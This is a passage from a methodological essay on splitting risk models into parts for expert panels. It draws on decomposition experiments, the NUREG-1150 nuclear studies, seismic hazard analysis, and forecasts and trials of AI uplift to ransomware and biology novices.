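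*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) describes a related bias, in which people's estimates lean toward giving every listed event an equal share. Suppose the true shares of break-ins are 60 percent by stolen password, 30 percent by software flaw and 10 percent by any other route, and that experts' answers lie a fifth of the way from the truth to an equal split. With these three categories, they give the other routes 14.7 percent. If the modeler replaces "any other route" with four named routes, each with a true share of 2.5 percent, the experts give the four a total of 21.3 percent, although the true total is still 10 percent.

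Long lists of alternative routes tend to raise the total estimate, and long chains of necessary steps can lower it if experts avoid probabilities near 1. A finely divided model usually contains both, and the modeler has no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. The modeler can test for the first effect by giving half the panel a short list and the other half a long one, then comparing the totals.

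### Experiments with answers that researchers could check

The earliest direct test, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975), gave 151 students up to five problems about quantities found in almanacs and company records. Each class was split at random. Half of the students got a direct question, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other half got its parts: the population, the percentages who smoked cigarettes, pipes and cigars or chewed tobacco, how much each kind of user consumed, how much tobacco each product contained, and how much the country exported. Each score was the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller, so 1 is perfect and 10 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten in either direction.

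The recomposed estimates were significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. The gains were largest where the students knew least. In the first group of students, the median error for tobacco fell from a factor of 103 to 2.1, and for rolls of Polaroid color film from 21 to 2.1. Across all groups, 64 percent of the direct estimates for tobacco were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of the recomposed ones. Splitting the question barely improved estimates of the number of families in the country, which students could estimate directly to within a factor of 1.4.

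MacGregor and Armstrong tested that pattern two decades later with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper. They assigned people at random to direct or divided versions of ten problems:

| Quantity (in the United States, except wheat) | True value | Direct estimate, typical error factor | Recomposed estimate, typical error factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
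| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
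| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones, although for five of the ten problems the difference could be due to chance. A reanalysis of a 1988 experiment showed the same contrast. For six problems with large, uncertain answers, splitting cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3.0, and for five easier problems it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) also found that estimates built from the parts were more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as one drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii.

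Splitting did worst on the question about Argentine immigrants, where people's answers to each part varied as much as their answers to the whole. This made v roughly equal to D, so the break-even condition could hold only if the errors offset one another. The gap between the top and bottom quarters of the answers grew from a factor of 10 when people answered directly to about 140 when their answers to the parts were combined. For wheat, where the parts were easier than the whole, the gap shrank from a factor of 2,000 to about 8.

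MacGregor and Armstrong recommend testing the question on about 20 people, asking for both the whole and the parts, and comparing the spread of the answers. If the direct answers agree more closely than the estimates calculated from the parts, the modeler should keep the question whole. The check misses any bias that all 20 people share. Asking people how sure they are is less informative. In the direct version, participants expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 11 percent were. In the divided version, they expected 33 percent, and 9 percent were.

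They suggest considering a split when a number has more than about seven digits, and mention that very small numbers, such as the 1-in-100-million chance of dying from botulism in a year, may cause the same difficulty. The annual probability of a catastrophic attack is also very small. The chance that a ransomware gang gets into a small company's network is much larger, about one in four in the earlier example, and incident responders already have a feel for it.

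Nodes in a risk model are often probabilities, and there is less evidence on those. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. The divided answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students retook the questionnaire. *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions* instead covers how much people value alternatives described by several attributes. Scoring each attribute separately reduced random error, but scoring five attributes had no significant advantage over scoring three. This fits the idea that most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions, though neither group scored more than five attributes.

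### Forecasts by people and by language models

More recent tests use questions about the future, which are closer to what a risk modeler asks. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in Spain in April 2019 whether three public figures would each take a particular action within 30 days. One question was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election. Each person first estimated the probability directly. They then estimated the lowest chance of winning at which May would call an election, and her chance of winning one. The researchers combined these two estimates using four rules.

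The rules gave very different results for the same answers. Suppose someone thinks that May would need a 50 percent chance of winning to call the election, and that she has a 70 percent chance. A rule that assumes she always picks the better option gives a probability of 1 that she calls it. A rule that divides her chance of winning by the sum of the two numbers gives 0.58, and a third rule, which uses exponentials, gives 0.55. The first of the four rules, which always gives 0, ½ or 1, did worse than the direct forecasts, and the other three did better.

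Some of that gain probably comes from caution. Gomez and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The rule with exponentials can never give a probability above 0.73 or below 0.27, which protects people who know little from large penalties. Recombining improved the worst forecasters' scores and harmed the best forecasters' scores, and about half of the recombined forecasts still scored worse than 0.25. People who changed their direct forecast after thinking about the parts improved by 0.05 on average, although 69 percent of participants did not change theirs. So a modeler may get some of the benefit by having experts work through the parts and then answer the whole question again.

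In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested subquestions on 500 forecasting questions about events in late 2025. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each question, a model researched and forecast them, and another model read the research and forecasts before giving one overall probability. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with subquestions did better in 94 percent of random resamplings of the questions. Nobody multiplied the partial forecasts together, so the test has no recomposed estimate. The subquestions also brought in more research, some of it two days newer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of dividing the question from the benefit of reading more.

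Neither people nor models seem especially good at choosing how to divide a question. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who divided two problems themselves with 11 who received a ready-made division. Those who made their own division did worse, though not significantly. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models answered two-step factual questions much better when the prompt supplied the subquestions than when they reasoned step by step on their own. One possible reason is that a model's own explanation doesn't follow the steps the question requires. The factual questions had definite answers, so we can learn little from the result about how to combine uncertain estimates.

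*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models choose the parts of a forecast. A crux, in the paper, is a subquestion on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. The researchers asked models to name the cruxes of 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus in advance, then compared the lists with the disagreements in the finished forecasts. The predicted cruxes matched those disagreements less often than randomly shuffled labels would have. For one game, a model predicted that free throws might decide the result, but its forecasts disagreed about how many times one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball. When naming the cruxes, the models had all the evidence used in the forecasts for the basketball games, but none of it for the Metaculus events.

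Reber and colleagues' forecasts came from repeated runs of the same model, which may disagree for different reasons than a panel of experts does. If human panels behave similarly, modelers would do better to collect a few complete direct estimates first, with reasons, and then split the question where the reasons differ. The private first round of the IDEA protocol already produces such estimates.

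### Splitting a question without changing who answers it

In the experiments on estimates and forecasts, the researchers either asked the same people both the whole question and the divided one, or drew the two groups from one pool. That is the right way to isolate the effect of dividing the question, but it doesn't test the main reason to divide a risk model finely, which is to give each part to the people who know it best. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that a forecaster could use different experts for different parts, but they did not try it. A proper test would need at least four groups: generalists who answer the whole question, generalists who answer the parts, specialists who answer the whole, and specialists who each answer only the part in their own field, which would be the only group with boundaries between experts.

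Using a different specialist for each part could reduce v in the break-even formula, because specialists know their own part better. It could also reduce r. When one person answers all four parts, a general tendency to overrate attackers affects every answer, while four people with different training and evidence are less likely to share it. In the earlier example of four factors with a standard deviation of 0.6 each, one person whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 produces a combined estimate with a standard deviation of 1.65, which is worse than the direct estimate's 1.5. Four people who are no more accurate individually, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.05, reduce this to 1.29. If they are also better informed, with a standard deviation of 0.4 each, it falls to 0.86.

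Those figures assume that all four people understand the whole pathway in the same way. If they don't, the misunderstanding adds its own error. When the four are no more accurate than the single expert, the variance of their combined estimate is 1.66, which is 0.59 below the direct estimate's 2.25. An independent error with a variance of 0.59 corresponds to a typical mistake of a factor of about 2.2. If the misunderstanding distorts the result by more than that, the modeler would do better to ask one person the whole question.

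## What each boundary between expert groups costs, and where to place it

Misunderstandings at the boundaries between specialists can cancel the advantage of using several of them. The modeler decides how many boundaries there are and how much information has to cross each one.

### Counting boundaries, pairs and conditional answers

When m communities each take one turn answering a chain, the model has m − 1 boundaries. The ransomware table has six questions for six communities, so it has five. Penetration testers could answer three consecutive nodes without creating a boundary. A chain that goes from testers to malware analysts and back to testers has two boundaries, although it involves only two communities.

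The number of possible dependencies grows faster than the number of nodes, because any two nodes might be correlated and n nodes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems* that five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have forty-five.

| Nodes in the chain | Boundaries if each node has its own community | Boundaries if three communities each take one stretch | Pairs that may be correlated |
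| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 45 |
| 20 | 19 | 2 | 190 |

Dividing one community's part of the model more finely therefore adds pairs of parameters but no boundaries. Most current AI risk models avoid estimating how each pair is correlated by assuming that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating every correlation is hardly practical, because each needs its own evidence, and the uncertainty in the estimates can defeat the purpose of adding them.

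Conditional answers grow fastest of all. If a node depends on k earlier quantities (its parents) and each has s possible states, the experts have to answer the question once for every combination, or sᵏ times:

| Parents of the node | 2 states each | 3 states each | 5 states each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 125 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 3,125 |

Each variable that crosses a boundary becomes a parent of the next group's node. Recovery engineers estimating the length of a shutdown might want to know whether the gang reached few, some or most of the machines, whether it reached the backups, and whether anyone noticed it early. They would then have to estimate the length for each of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. A node with three parents of three states each would need 27 questions, which would take a panel more than a day at the 15 to 20 questions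 a day that Hemming and colleagues advise.

### What a handover leaves out

At a boundary, the later group has to estimate what happens in a situation that another group defined. It learns about that situation only through the interface variable and has to imagine whatever the variable doesn't record.

In the earlier count of 1,000 ransomware attempts, 250 got into the network and 100 of those spread, a rate of 0.4. Suppose that 50 of the 250 got in through an administrator's account and 80 percent of those spread, while the other 200 got in through an ordinary employee's account and 30 percent of those spread. The total that spread is still 40 + 60 = 100. If the interface variable records only that a gang "got in", the penetration testers must guess the mix of accounts. Testers who usually start from an ordinary account would answer 0.3, and the final result would be a quarter too low, even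 though the responders were right about entry and the testers were right about the situation they had in mind.

Recording the type of account requires one more question, but it removes this error and keeps the model correct when AI changes the mix of accounts. If an AI system writes such convincing emails that another 150 gangs get in, all with ordinary accounts, then 40 + 105 = 145 of the 400 gangs now inside spread. A modeler who kept the old average of 0.4 would calculate 160. No gang has become worse at spreading, but the average has fallen to 0.36 because a larger share of the gangs inside have ordinary accounts. A model that doesn't record account type would therefore need a negative uplift at the spreading step, where the AI system did nothing.

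An interface can also leave out uncertainty. After Chernobyl, European institutes began to build RODOS, a system to help governments choose countermeasures in a nuclear emergency. Different groups of scientists designed its modules to work independently. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) reports that the builders ended up passing only a list of averages from one module to the next, which in effect ignored the uncertainty around them. An average is enough when the next calculation is a simple multiplication, but many calculations are not. For example, a hospital might be able to work around 100 locked computers, while an attack locks either 20 or 140 with equal probability. The average is 80, so a cost model that receives only the average shows no disruption, although half of all attacks cause it.

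When separate panels assess two events, the dependence between the events is the easiest thing to lose. Separate panels may make less correlated errors than a single panel, but nobody answers both questions, so nobody is likely to notice that one event affects the other. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with two conditions that must both hold before contaminated food reaches the public. In a sample of 100 items, each condition holds for 50, but both hold for only 5. If one panel sees the total for the first condition and another sees the total for the second, each estimates a probability of 0.5, and the modeler multiplies them to get 0.25. The joint record gives about 0.05, a fifth of that.

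Asking the second panel a conditional question would have given 5 out of 50, or 0.1, and therefore the correct 0.05. But the panel can answer that question only if it has seen the joint record. Smith and colleagues therefore advise choosing panels to match the available measurements as well as the fields of expertise. If only incident responders have files that follow gangs from entry to spreading, they should help answer the questions for both nodes, even though penetration testers know more about networks.

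Groups that work apart may also differ in how cautious they are. *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), warns that combined risk estimates can be skewed when analysts model some hazards in detail with realistic assumptions and others roughly with pessimistic ones. In a chain of attack steps, a panel that overestimates the attacker's chances to be safe will make its step look like the easiest, and a defender who budgets using the model may spend money there.

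### Where to cut

These losses suggest a rule. The modeler should place a boundary where few quantities cross it, where people on both sides can observe those quantities, and where nothing else about the earlier stage changes the later answer once they are known. In probability notation, this last condition is

P(later event | interface variables, everything else earlier) = P(later event | interface variables)

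A modeler can test a boundary by asking the later group of experts, for example, "You know that the gang has an ordinary employee's account. What else about how it got in would change your answer?" If the experts name one more thing that both groups can observe, the modeler can add it to the interface. If they name six, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

An illustrative comparison of three possible boundaries in the ransomware chain shows how much they can differ:

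| Boundary | What has to cross it | Who can observe it | What else matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between getting in and exploring the network | Type of account; part of the network | Responders find both in logs, and testers choose both as a starting point | The gang's skill |
| Between obtaining administrator rights and spreading | Passwords stolen, tools installed, machines mapped, alerts raised | Mostly the people doing the job | A lot, because the two steps overlap |
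| Between locking the files and counting the cost | Number of machines; state of the backups | Responders and recovery engineers, on the same case | Little |

The middle boundary is the worst because it splits a single job, and the testers would have to write down most of what they know to hand it over. The other two are better, but the gang's skill complicates the boundary after entry. Skilled gangs do better on both sides of it, and neither group can read skill directly from a log. Both groups could instead use a substitute they can see, such as whether the gang wrote its own tools. They could also run the whole chain separately for skilled and unskilled gangs, which would double the number of questions.

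The parts of the rule can conflict. Adding a quantity to the interface makes it more likely that the later group needs nothing else from the earlier one, but it also multiplies the number of conditional answers the later group must give. It makes sense to add a quantity only if the later group's answer varies a lot with it and its distribution is likely to change, as the mix of accounts did when the AI system started writing emails.

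### Four analyses and three boundaries in NUREG-1150

The fullest precedent is a study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), known by its report number, NUREG-1150. NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) estimates the risk to the public from accidents at five American nuclear power plants. Four analyses follow one another, with three boundaries between them:

| Analysis | Question | What it passes on | Number per plant |
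| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident frequency | Which combinations of failures damage the reactor core, and how often? | Plant damage states | About 25, usually condensed into about 10 |
| Accident progression | What happens to the core, and does the containment building hold? | Accident progression bins | A few hundred to a few thousand |
| Source term | How much radioactive material escapes, and when? | Source term groups | About 50 |
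| Consequences | How much harm follows outside the plant? | Measures of harm, such as deaths | 8 |

The methods volume, by Gorham, Breeding and colleagues (1993), *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, defines each state, bin or group as a set of accidents that give the next analysis similar starting conditions. The analysts can then calculate once for each set instead of once for each accident. To find the annual risk, they add up, over all the routes through the sets,

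(frequency of the damage state) × P(bin | state) × P(source term group | bin) × (harm from the group)

The third factor is always 0 or 1, because each bin belongs to exactly one source term group. Suppose one damage state at a plant occurs 10 times in a million years and leads to a large release 1 percent of the time. Another occurs twice in a million years but leads to a large release 10 percent of the time. Large releases then occur 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 times in a million years, and the rarer state causes two-thirds of them. An analyst who stopped after the first boundary would have wrongly ranked the more frequent state as more important.

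At Surry, a plant in Virginia, a seven-letter code describes each damage state. The letters record whether the reactor's cooling circuit has a break, whether emergency cooling works, whether anything is removing heat from the containment building, whether there is electric power, where the emergency water supply has gone, whether the steam generators are removing heat, and whether the seals of the coolant pumps have cooling. NRC works through one example in full, a fast station blackout. The plant has lost its electric power, the cooling circuit is intact, and the steam-driven pump that should feed the steam generators has failed at the start. The analysts put the frequency at about 5 per million years of operation.

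The seven letters allow 46,080 combinations. Many are impossible, and only 25 of the rest had estimated frequencies above the analysts' cutoff of one in ten million years. This interface is wide, but it follows the placement rule in two ways. The boundary lies at the onset of core damage, a physical event that both groups recognize. The designers also chose the seven characteristics they understood to matter for accident progression, so the needs of the later analysis determined the categories used in the earlier one.

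The NRC convened panels of experts from industry, national laboratories and universities for the most important uncertain quantities. Separate panels covered events inside the reactor vessel, the loads on the containment building, the strength of its structure, the reaction between the molten core and concrete, and the release of radioactive material.

The boundary between the panels on loads and on strength was particularly good because a structural engineer can estimate the building's strength without knowing how a core melts. One group estimated how far the pressure would rise when the reactor vessel broke, and the other estimated the pressure at which the building would fail. The building fails if the load exceeds the strength. With invented figures, if the load and strength are independent and normally distributed, with means of 400 and 700 kilopascals and standard deviations of 100,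 their difference has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of about 141, and the probability of failure is about 1.7 percent. A single pressure omits how suddenly the load arrives, which would matter for an explosion.

NUREG-1150 also dealt with uncertainties that several analyses share. The analysts ran the whole calculation about 200 times for a plant. In each run they drew one value for each of more than 100 uncertain parameters and used that value in every analysis that needed it. For example, if the containment building was weak in one analysis, it was weak in all the others in that run. NRC quotes a review that called the study's disciplined elicitation of expert opinion an important advance over earlier methods.

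### What the grouping lost

Grouping accidents into bins made the calculation possible. An accident progression tree with N questions and two answers to each has 2ᴺ paths. Many questions had more than two answers, so Gorham and colleagues estimated that the number was closer to 3ᴺ or 4ᴺ. The bins for Surry keep 11 characteristics of each path, such as when the containment building fails and when the water sprays operate, and discard the answers to most of the questions.

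Grouping also kept the experts from giving precise results for most issues, even where they understood the physics fairly well, because each group covered a range of starting conditions. A wide category at a boundary therefore hides detail and also adds to the spread in the next panel's answers. More research on the physics would not reduce this added spread.

Discarding unlikely bins would have been a mistake. After a slow blackout at Surry, the most likely bin has a probability of 17 percent, and in it the containment building holds. The most likely bin in which the reactor vessel breaks and the building fails early ranks 64th, with a probability of about 1 in 800. Early failure gives people nearby the least time to leave, so keeping only the 20 most likely bins would have removed some of the worst outcomes.

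At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the categories used in the first analysis did not fit the second. The analysts had defined some accident sequences so broadly that different versions of one sequence belonged in different damage states. They had to build extra event trees, called bridge trees, to sort them. An AI risk modeler would face the same problem if threat analysts treated ransomware attacks as one category but recovery engineers needed to separate attacks that lock files from attacks that only steal data.

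Peach Bottom also had accident sequences in which an earlier step depended on a later one. In these "core vulnerable" sequences, the core still has cooling, but nothing is removing heat from the containment building. If the building fails, the failure may break the core's cooling system and damage the core. The first analysis therefore needed a result from the second to calculate the frequency of core damage, so the analysts talked to each other directly and passed the result back. Attackers and defenders create a similar dependence. If a gang locks a few machines early and the company disconnects its network in response, the probability that the attack spreads depends on a step that the model places later.

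At the last boundary, the analysts gave the consequence model one average release for each source term group. To limit the accuracy lost by averaging, they grouped releases by their potential for early and long-term health effects and the warning time they would allow, the properties the next calculation uses. The study left out the uncertainty in the consequence model, except for the weather on the day of the accident.

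### Narrower interfaces for earthquakes and fallout

Studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites have one of the narrowest interfaces in risk analysis. In the United States they follow guidelines that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) first issued in 1997. One team of geologists and seismologists describes the sources: where faults could rupture, how often, and with what magnitude. Another team estimates how strongly the ground shakes. The ground-motion team needs the magnitude of the earthquake, its distance from the site and a few further details, such as the type of fault. The annual rate of shaking above some level a is then the sum, over all combinations of magnitude and distance, of

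(rate of earthquakes of that magnitude at that distance) × P(shaking above a | magnitude, distance)

For example, a magnitude 6 earthquake at 20 kilometers might happen once in 1,000 years and exceed the level 10 percent of the time, a rate of 0.0001 a year. A magnitude 7 earthquake at 50 kilometers might happen once in 5,000 years and exceed it 20 percent of the time, a rate of 0.00004 a year. The total rate is then 0.00014 a year, or about once in 7,000 years.

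Even this interface fails if the teams define a variable differently. A rupture can start 60 kilometers from a site and run 50 kilometers toward it. The source team would record a distance of 60 kilometers if it measured to the point where the rupture starts, and the ground-motion team would record 10 if it measured to the nearest part of the rupture. Both teams would use the same name and unit, so nobody would notice the mismatch from the numbers alone. Magnitude and distance also don't record which way the rupture runs, although the shaking is usually stronger in that direction. Still, the seismic teams have much less to agree on than Surry's seven-letter code required, and each can revise its part without asking the other to start again.

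NUREG-1150 left out the uncertainty in the models that calculate what happens to people after a release. The NRC and the European Commission jointly studied that uncertainty in the 1990s. Some coefficients in these models have meaning only inside a particular formula, so the organizers asked their panels about quantities that someone could measure, at least in principle, such as the concentration of a material at a given distance downwind. The analysts then worked backwards from the answers to the coefficients, as in the Dutch study of Campylobacter.

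Working backwards in this way can make it easier to pass information across a boundary. Suppose a model assumes a plume's width in meters is a × xᵇ, where x is the distance in kilometers. Asking for b would exclude any expert who uses a different formula. If the experts instead say the plume is about 100 meters wide at 1 kilometer and 800 meters wide at 10 kilometers, the modeler can calculate that a is 100 and b is about 0.9. The modeler can still use these answers if the formula later changes.

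### When panels can work apart

Smith and colleagues call a system that combines the results of several panels an integrating decision support system, and they work out when such a system is coherent. They judge this against an imaginary person who adopts each panel's beliefs about its own subject. If panels working separately produce the combined result this person would reach after seeing all the evidence, separating them loses nothing. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) applies the theory to a real problem. Each panel defers to the others on their subjects and adopts their models, reasoning and evaluations.

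In plain terms, the panels can work apart if four things are true:

1. All the panels agree beforehand on the variables, on which of them depend on which, on the decisions under consideration and on how to value the outcomes.
2. The model uses only evidence that all the panels share, plus each panel's own evidence about its own nodes.
3. A panel's private evidence tells nobody anything about another panel's nodes, and no two panels use the same private evidence.
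4. Given what everyone knows, learning the true value of one panel's node would not change the estimate of any other panel's node.

The first requirement includes deciding who supplies each shared quantity. For example, the price of oil affects farming, transport and what households can afford. If three panels each forecast it separately, the food model might combine cheap oil on farms with expensive oil in lorries, so all three must use the same forecast.

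We can test these requirements on the ransomware chain, using three nodes and three panels. Responders estimate that 25% of attempts get in, penetration testers estimate that 40% of those spread, and recovery engineers estimate that 50% of those end with locked files. Together, these estimates imply that 5% of attempts end with locked files.

Suppose first that the responders receive new records. Their estimate of 0.25 came from 100 attempts, 25 of which got in. The new records cover another 100 attempts, 35 of which got in, so the responders raise their estimate to 60 out of 200, or 0.30, and the product becomes 0.06. The new records concern only entry, so one person with all the evidence would make the same change, and the panels can work separately.

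Next, suppose all three panels read an industry report that AI has doubled the share of attempts that end with locked files. Each panel doubles its estimate, to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and the product is 0.40. One person making all three estimates would apply the doubling once and get 0.10. Each panel's revision looks sensible to its members, but together the revisions count the same evidence three times, which violates the third requirement.

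The last case violates the fourth requirement. Nobody knows whether the next AI system will be able to run attacks. If it can't, the three rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and if it can, they are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the panels report the averages, again 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, whose product is 0.05. But the rates are either all low or all high, so the product is either 0.004 or 0.192. These average to 0.098, nearly twice the 0.05 from the panels' answers.

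| What happens | Panels working apart | One person with all the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New records about entry only | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All three panels use the same report | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The rates depend on an unknown capability of the AI system | 0.05 | 0.098 |

The modeler can repair the last case by giving the AI system's capability its own node, like the "skill" node in the earlier gang example. Each panel then gives one rate for a capable system and one for an incapable system, for six answers instead of three, and someone else estimates how likely the system is to be capable. In an AI risk model, the fourth requirement will usually fail without such a node, because the capabilities of one AI system affect nearly every step.

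Evidence about the whole chain bears on the product of the three rates, so no panel can use it alone. Suppose an insurer has records of 100 attempts that show only whether each ended with locked files. If the modeler adds these records to the model, the panels' estimates become linked. A higher entry rate would imply a lower rate at one of the other steps, so no panel could revise its node without consulting the others. Smith and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on which evidence the system will admit, and they point out that evidence left out can still serve as a check. For example, if the model gives each attempt a 0.05 chance of ending with locked files and none of the insurer's 100 attempts did, the modeler has good reason to reopen the panels' answers, because that result would occur less than 1 time in 100 if the model were right.

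Researchers can also design experiments that fit the division of the model. A trial might start every participant from the same ordinary account, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI agent, and record who spreads through the network. Its results would inform only the penetration testers' node. If participants instead attempt the entire attack and researchers record only who finishes, the results describe the whole chain, and no single panel can use them.

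## Keeping questions broad for generalist forecasters

A generalist estimating the whole chain at once can start from the insurer's 100 records, which no single panel could use, and adjust for whatever has changed since. Keeping the question whole also removes the boundaries between steps, so nobody has to agree on an interface variable or work through a table of conditional answers. The estimator can allow for routes that the modeler never listed. The modeler can pool all the answers because everyone estimates the same outcome.

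Pooling helps most when experts are scarce. If N people each have an error variance of V, and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the average of their answers (in logarithms) has a variance of

V × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

Suppose a modeler can recruit 12 people. As in the earlier example, one person's direct estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5, and a specialist's estimate of each of four factors has one of 0.6, with unrelated errors from factor to factor. The modeler can put the whole question to all 12 people or give each factor to three specialists:

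| Correlation between people's errors | Error when 12 people answer the whole question | Error when 3 specialists answer each of 4 parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

With one answer to each question, dividing gave a smaller error (1.2 against 1.5). With 12 people, each part gets only a quarter of the answers, so dividing is worse unless the correlation between people's errors is above about 0.27. Pooling can't remove an error that everybody shares, so the broad question loses its advantage when the whole panel has the same misconception.

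The drawback of a broad question is that its answer explains less about the risk. If a panel estimates that 5 percent of ransomware attempts succeed, a company can't tell from the figure whether to spend money on email filters or on backups. When new evidence arrives about one step, the modeler has no separate estimate for that step to revise and must ask the whole panel again.

### One outcome for 68 people

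*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports a survey about one broad outcome. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Each estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI language models could do by early 2026.

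The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Some other AI capabilities raised the estimate by about as much. The generalists' estimates were similar, even though 59 percent of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Nobody yet knows whether either group was right, but the modeler would have lost little by recruiting generalists instead for this question.

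A broad question can also measure how much experts expect a safeguard to reduce risk. The median expert estimated a 1.25 percent risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse of the AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, but they don't show how much each measure would contribute.

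The experts and generalists were much worse at predicting when these capabilities would arrive. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

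This error about AI progress affected the broad estimate too. An unconditional risk is an average over the cases in which AI does and doesn't have the capability. If someone gives 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent with the capability, the probability they assign to the capability is at most 20 percent (0.3 ÷ 1.5), even if they put the risk without it at zero. These figures are medians, which come from different people, so the limit is exact only for an individual. The correct probability was 100 percent, and only the conditional question exposed the error. This is another reason to give the AI system's capability, which testers can measure, its own node, even in a very coarse model.

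### Predicting a laboratory trial

The institute's next survey asked about something researchers could check. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, had run an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned participants either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three.

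In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. Thirty were superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
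| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The most accurate fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between their medians was statistically significant. The order of the groups held in just over 75 percent of random resamplings.

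The ratios in the table suggest that the virologists' big error was the baseline, where they thought almost a third of unaided novices would succeed. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, which is less than the superforecasters expected and close to the best estimate from the trial. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and put the multiplier for the core sequence at 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists may have misjudged the baseline because they mostly see beginners who are being taught. They know the procedures, but few have watched anyone learn them alone.

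Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, wrote in an article for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) that novices' unaided ability had been a major point of disagreement and that the trial helped settle it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A node is worth that expense only if it matters a great deal to the final risk, but once someone has measured it, neither generalists nor specialists have to guess its value.

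The trial also shows what the whole and the parts can each reveal. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Product of the three rates | 1.2% | 2.0% |
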